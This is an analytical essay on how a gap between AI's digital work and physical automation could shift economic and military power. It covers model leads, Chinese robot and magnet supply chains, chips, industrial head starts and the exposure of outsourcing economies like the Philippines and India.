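A lead of a few months is worth a lot only while AI keeps learning to do valuable new work. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes closed models as continually unlocking more valuable tasks, while costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task. A simple model shows how much of the market this protects. If the value of the work AI can do doubles every *T* months, and free models lag by *L* months, the share that only the leaders can do is

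protected share = 1 − 2^(−*L* ÷ *T*)

| Time for the value of AI's work to double | Protected share with a 3-month lag | Protected share with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 75% |
| 1 year | 16% | 50% |
| 3 years | 6% | 21% |

During a long gap, the leading AI developers' share of the income from AI should shrink. Once AI can do nearly all digital work, these developers have few new digital tasks left to automate, and free models catch up on the tasks already automated. More of the income would then go to whoever owned the chips, energy supplies and physical assets.

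Several things could keep the income with a few AI companies. If AI does most AI research, the leaders' better models might help them turn a three-month lead into a lead of a year or more. Leaders could also stop selling their best models and use them to compete with their own customers. Governments might ban open-weight models because criminals can use them, or companies such as Moonshot might stop giving them away. Some work also depends on being better than an opponent. A bank whose trading model is slightly worse than its rival's can lose money on every trade, so it would pay a great deal for the best model even if a free one could do the job well.

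### Robots made in China

China dominates the production of humanoid robots. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global data cited in *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (Chi and Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. Most of these robots stayed in China. Smart Analytics Global puts China's share of demand above 85%, while IDC's figure is 77.9%, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

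So far this has produced little income. IDC values the world market for those six months at just over $740 million. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) says that Unitree, the second-largest maker, earned a profit of 387 million yuan (about $57 million) in the first nine months of the year. Nvidia earned that much roughly every two hours. The 97% matters mainly because it has given China the factories, suppliers and experienced engineers it would need if robots suddenly became useful.

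Industrial robots are a better measure of physical automation today. These are the machines installed in 2025, from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*:

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
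| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China accounted for 59% of the robots installed worldwide, about nine times the United States' share. Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, up from 30% in 2020, although foreign suppliers' sales there grew faster than Chinese suppliers' sales in 2025.

China's factories still rely much more on people than these totals suggest. The Robot Report puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 factory workers, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea, and ranks the United States eighth, ahead of China. China has so many robots partly because it has more than 100 million factory workers, about eight times as many as the United States. That workforce would be a major asset during a long gap.

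The federation expects annual installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which is far slower than an industrial explosion.

### Parts, magnets and chips

More than half of the hundred key suppliers of humanoid robot parts, such as reducers, servo motors and 3D-vision sensors, are Chinese, according to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for Tesla's Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. At the higher price, an American robot would have to last almost three times as long to replace human labour as cheaply. Japanese companies are also very strong in precision reducers, so the United States can buy some of these parts elsewhere.

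Magnets are harder to replace. Robot joints use strong, light magnets made with rare-earth metals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of the metals and magnets that contain them. Ford shut a Chicago car factory for about a week in May because it ran short of magnets, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

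The United States has started to build its own supply of rare-earth magnets. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The company plans to open a factory in about 2028 that would bring American magnet production to about 10,000 tonnes a year. If a humanoid needs 3 kilograms of magnets, the full output would be enough for about 3 million humanoids a year, but cars, missiles and wind turbines also use these magnets.

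China depends on other countries for the chips that train and run the best AI. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States has restricted sales of top AI chips since 2022. In 2025, the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing power of the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI tracked, and China hosted 15%. Chinese companies have still produced a model only months behind the best. But a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model, so it has less digital labour even if each copy is just as good.

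### Which country benefits from the gap

Whether chips or factories matter more depends on how easily digital work can replace physical work. For example, two hypothetical countries might both produce output according to the production function used earlier. One has 100 units of digital work and 1 of physical work, while the other has 10 units of digital work and 2 of physical work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output of the country with more chips | Output of the country with more factories |
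|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 31 | 4.5 |

The country with more factories produces more if the elasticity is below about 0.86. Since a low elasticity seemed the safer assumption for a very large increase in digital work, a long gap would probably favour China's mix of assets over America's. However, the table leaves out trade. A country could sell digital work and buy goods, as long as other countries still wanted its digital work and would sell it goods. Both conditions might fail in a conflict.

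China's government already aims its policy at physical automation. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the country's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses and stresses technological self-reliance. In March 2025 officials announced a state-backed fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for fields such as robotics and AI. The policy could waste a lot of money. In November 2025 the government's planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar.

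American policy in 2025 was more piecemeal. In its July AI Action Plan, the government told officials to work with industry on supply problems in robot and drone manufacturing. In September the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations can lead to tariffs. Tariffs would help American robot makers but make automation more expensive for other American factories, so the overall effect on physical production could easily be negative.

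### What a head start is worth

Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The general formula is

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A short lead doesn't give a country a much larger economy during the gap between cognitive and physical automation. Until robots replace workers, the country has nobody to staff extra factories, so its output can't keep doubling quickly. If its economy grows 3.5% a year, doubling every 20 years, a two-year lead adds only about 7% to its output.

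Even after robots can replace workers, the advantage takes time to appear. In Binder's simplified model of the transition, with the same *g* and *k* as before, an economy that invests 13% of its output in robots has raised its total output by only 17% after two years. If a rival of the same size then starts investing the same share, the leader produces about twice as much as the rival in year six and three times as much in year ten. The rival would therefore have several years to catch up, copy the technology or threaten war.

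The fourfold figure also depends on both countries starting with the same industrial base. China does about 28% of the world's manufacturing and the United States about 17%. If output in both countries eventually doubled every year, a two-year American lead would give the United States about 2.4 times China's output, while a two-year Chinese lead would give China 6.6 times America's. The United States would need a lead of almost nine months to match China's output.

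Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought warn that a fast industrial explosion could give the leading country a decisive economic and military advantage. Growth might speed up as robots got cheaper to build. If the doubling time fell to six months, a two-year lead would make the leading country's industry 16 times as large as its rival's.

If the gap is short, the most valuable assets would be those needed to start this growth: robot-control software, robot parts, electricity, and permission to build. A large population would matter much less. Binder notes that a small country with an automated industrial base could field more firepower than a much bigger country without one. China looks well placed in this case too, because it could probably close a software gap of a few months more easily than the United States could build the parts factories it lacks, which would take years. American control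 of the best chips could offset China's advantage if robots needed a lot of computing power, or if AI helped the United States build factories unusually fast.

In a long gap, countries would have to rely on the factories, weapons and skilled workers they already had. Shipbuilding is an extreme example. China builds more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, and the United States builds well under 1%. AI could design a warship and plan its construction in days, but American shipyards would still need welders and dry docks. American allies that have both, such as Japan and South Korea, would become more important.

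### What a state can do with digital work alone

Abundant digital work would probably change the balance of power fastest in hacking, which needs almost no physical production. A government with millions of capable AI agents could look for weaknesses in every important computer system at once and repair its own. The American government has already treated one model as a strategic asset. Binder reports that it temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release because of the model's hacking abilities.

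The countries with the most advanced digital economies have the most to lose from hacking. If a three-month lag is typical, a government would have little time to fix its systems before many others had similar tools.

Software can also make existing weapons much better. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that AI guidance for the last part of a drone's flight could raise its chance of hitting the target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That is like having four or more times as many drones without building a new factory. Such gains mostly come once, and the other side can respond with decoys or its own software update. Countries also still have to build the drones, and Ukraine and Russia have both relied heavily on Chinese parts to do so.

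New designs are less useful to a country that can't produce them. Before 2022, the United States made about 14,000 of its standard artillery shells a month. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States set out to make 100,000 a month, and by mid-2025 it had reached about 40,000. The delays came from building production lines, obtaining explosives and training people, even though money was available and no better shell had to be invented.

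Weapons research might speed up a lot, but new alloys and jet engines would still have to be physically tested. Code-breaking would avoid this delay because it needs only computers. For other nuclear powers, the most worrying result would be a way to find their missile submarines or disable their launch systems. Unless a rival achieved this, they could still deter it, even if it were much more productive.

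### Countries that sell office work

Countries that sell digital services abroad could lose one of their main sources of income early in the gap. The Philippines is among the most exposed. Its call centres and other outsourcing firms earned about $38 billion in 2024, equal to around 8% of GDP, and employed about 1.8 million people.

Low wages would protect these workers somewhat, but not for long. The industry earns roughly $21,000 a year per worker, or about $10 an hour. An AI that costs $20 an hour could replace a $50-an-hour American office worker but not a Filipino one. But if the price of a given AI task kept halving every six months, it would fall from $50 to $10 in about 14 months.

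The Philippines also received about $38 billion in 2024 from citizens living abroad. Many of them do physical work as nurses, carers, sailors, cleaners and builders. During a long gap, wages for such work could rise in rich countries while call centres shrank at home. Whether the money they sent home made up for the losses would depend largely on how many workers other countries let in. Call-centre workers also can't become nurses without years of training.

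India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, only around 1% of the country's workers, but it exported some $224 billion of services. India's surplus in services trade paid for about two thirds of its deficit in goods. A collapse in services exports would make imported oil and machinery harder to afford, including for people who don't work in offices. But cheap AI doctors, tutors and lawyers could be worth more to India than to countries that already have plenty of human ones.

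Evidence from 2025 and early 2026 is mixed. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, but blamed mismatched skills more than AI. In February 2026 an index of Indian technology shares fell by about 6% in a day after Anthropic released tools for automating office work, though this reflected investors' fears rather than observed effects. The outsourcing industry in the Philippines still expected to add jobs in 2025. All of this evidence predates the large improvement in AI's performance on freelance projects in late 2026.

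### Countries with workers or minerals

If physical labour became scarce worldwide, countries with many manual workers would gain only if those workers could take jobs abroad or employers could move jobs to those countries. Migration can grow quickly when a government wants it to. After Israel barred most Palestinian workers in October 2023, it brought in about 16,000 Indians, mainly for construction, within roughly a year. But rich countries often restrict immigration even when employers badly need workers.

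Factories could instead move to the workers. India's robot installations have grown by an average of 27% a year since 2020, which suggests that its manufacturing is modernising, but China still installs more than 30 times as many. AI guidance could help new factories in India train staff and avoid common mistakes. But investors might hesitate if they expected robots to make cheap labour unimportant before a new factory had paid for itself.

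Minerals could keep their value after robots arrive, because robots need them too. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt, stopped exporting it in February 2025 and switched to quotas in October. Cobalt's price more than doubled. But high prices encourage substitutes, and many electric cars already use batteries with no cobalt.

Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's fully automated economy, so most countries couldn't live off minerals unless prices rose enormously. Owning a mineral deposit doesn't guarantee the profit from it either. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, but Chinese companies control about three quarters of the country's nickel refining capacity.
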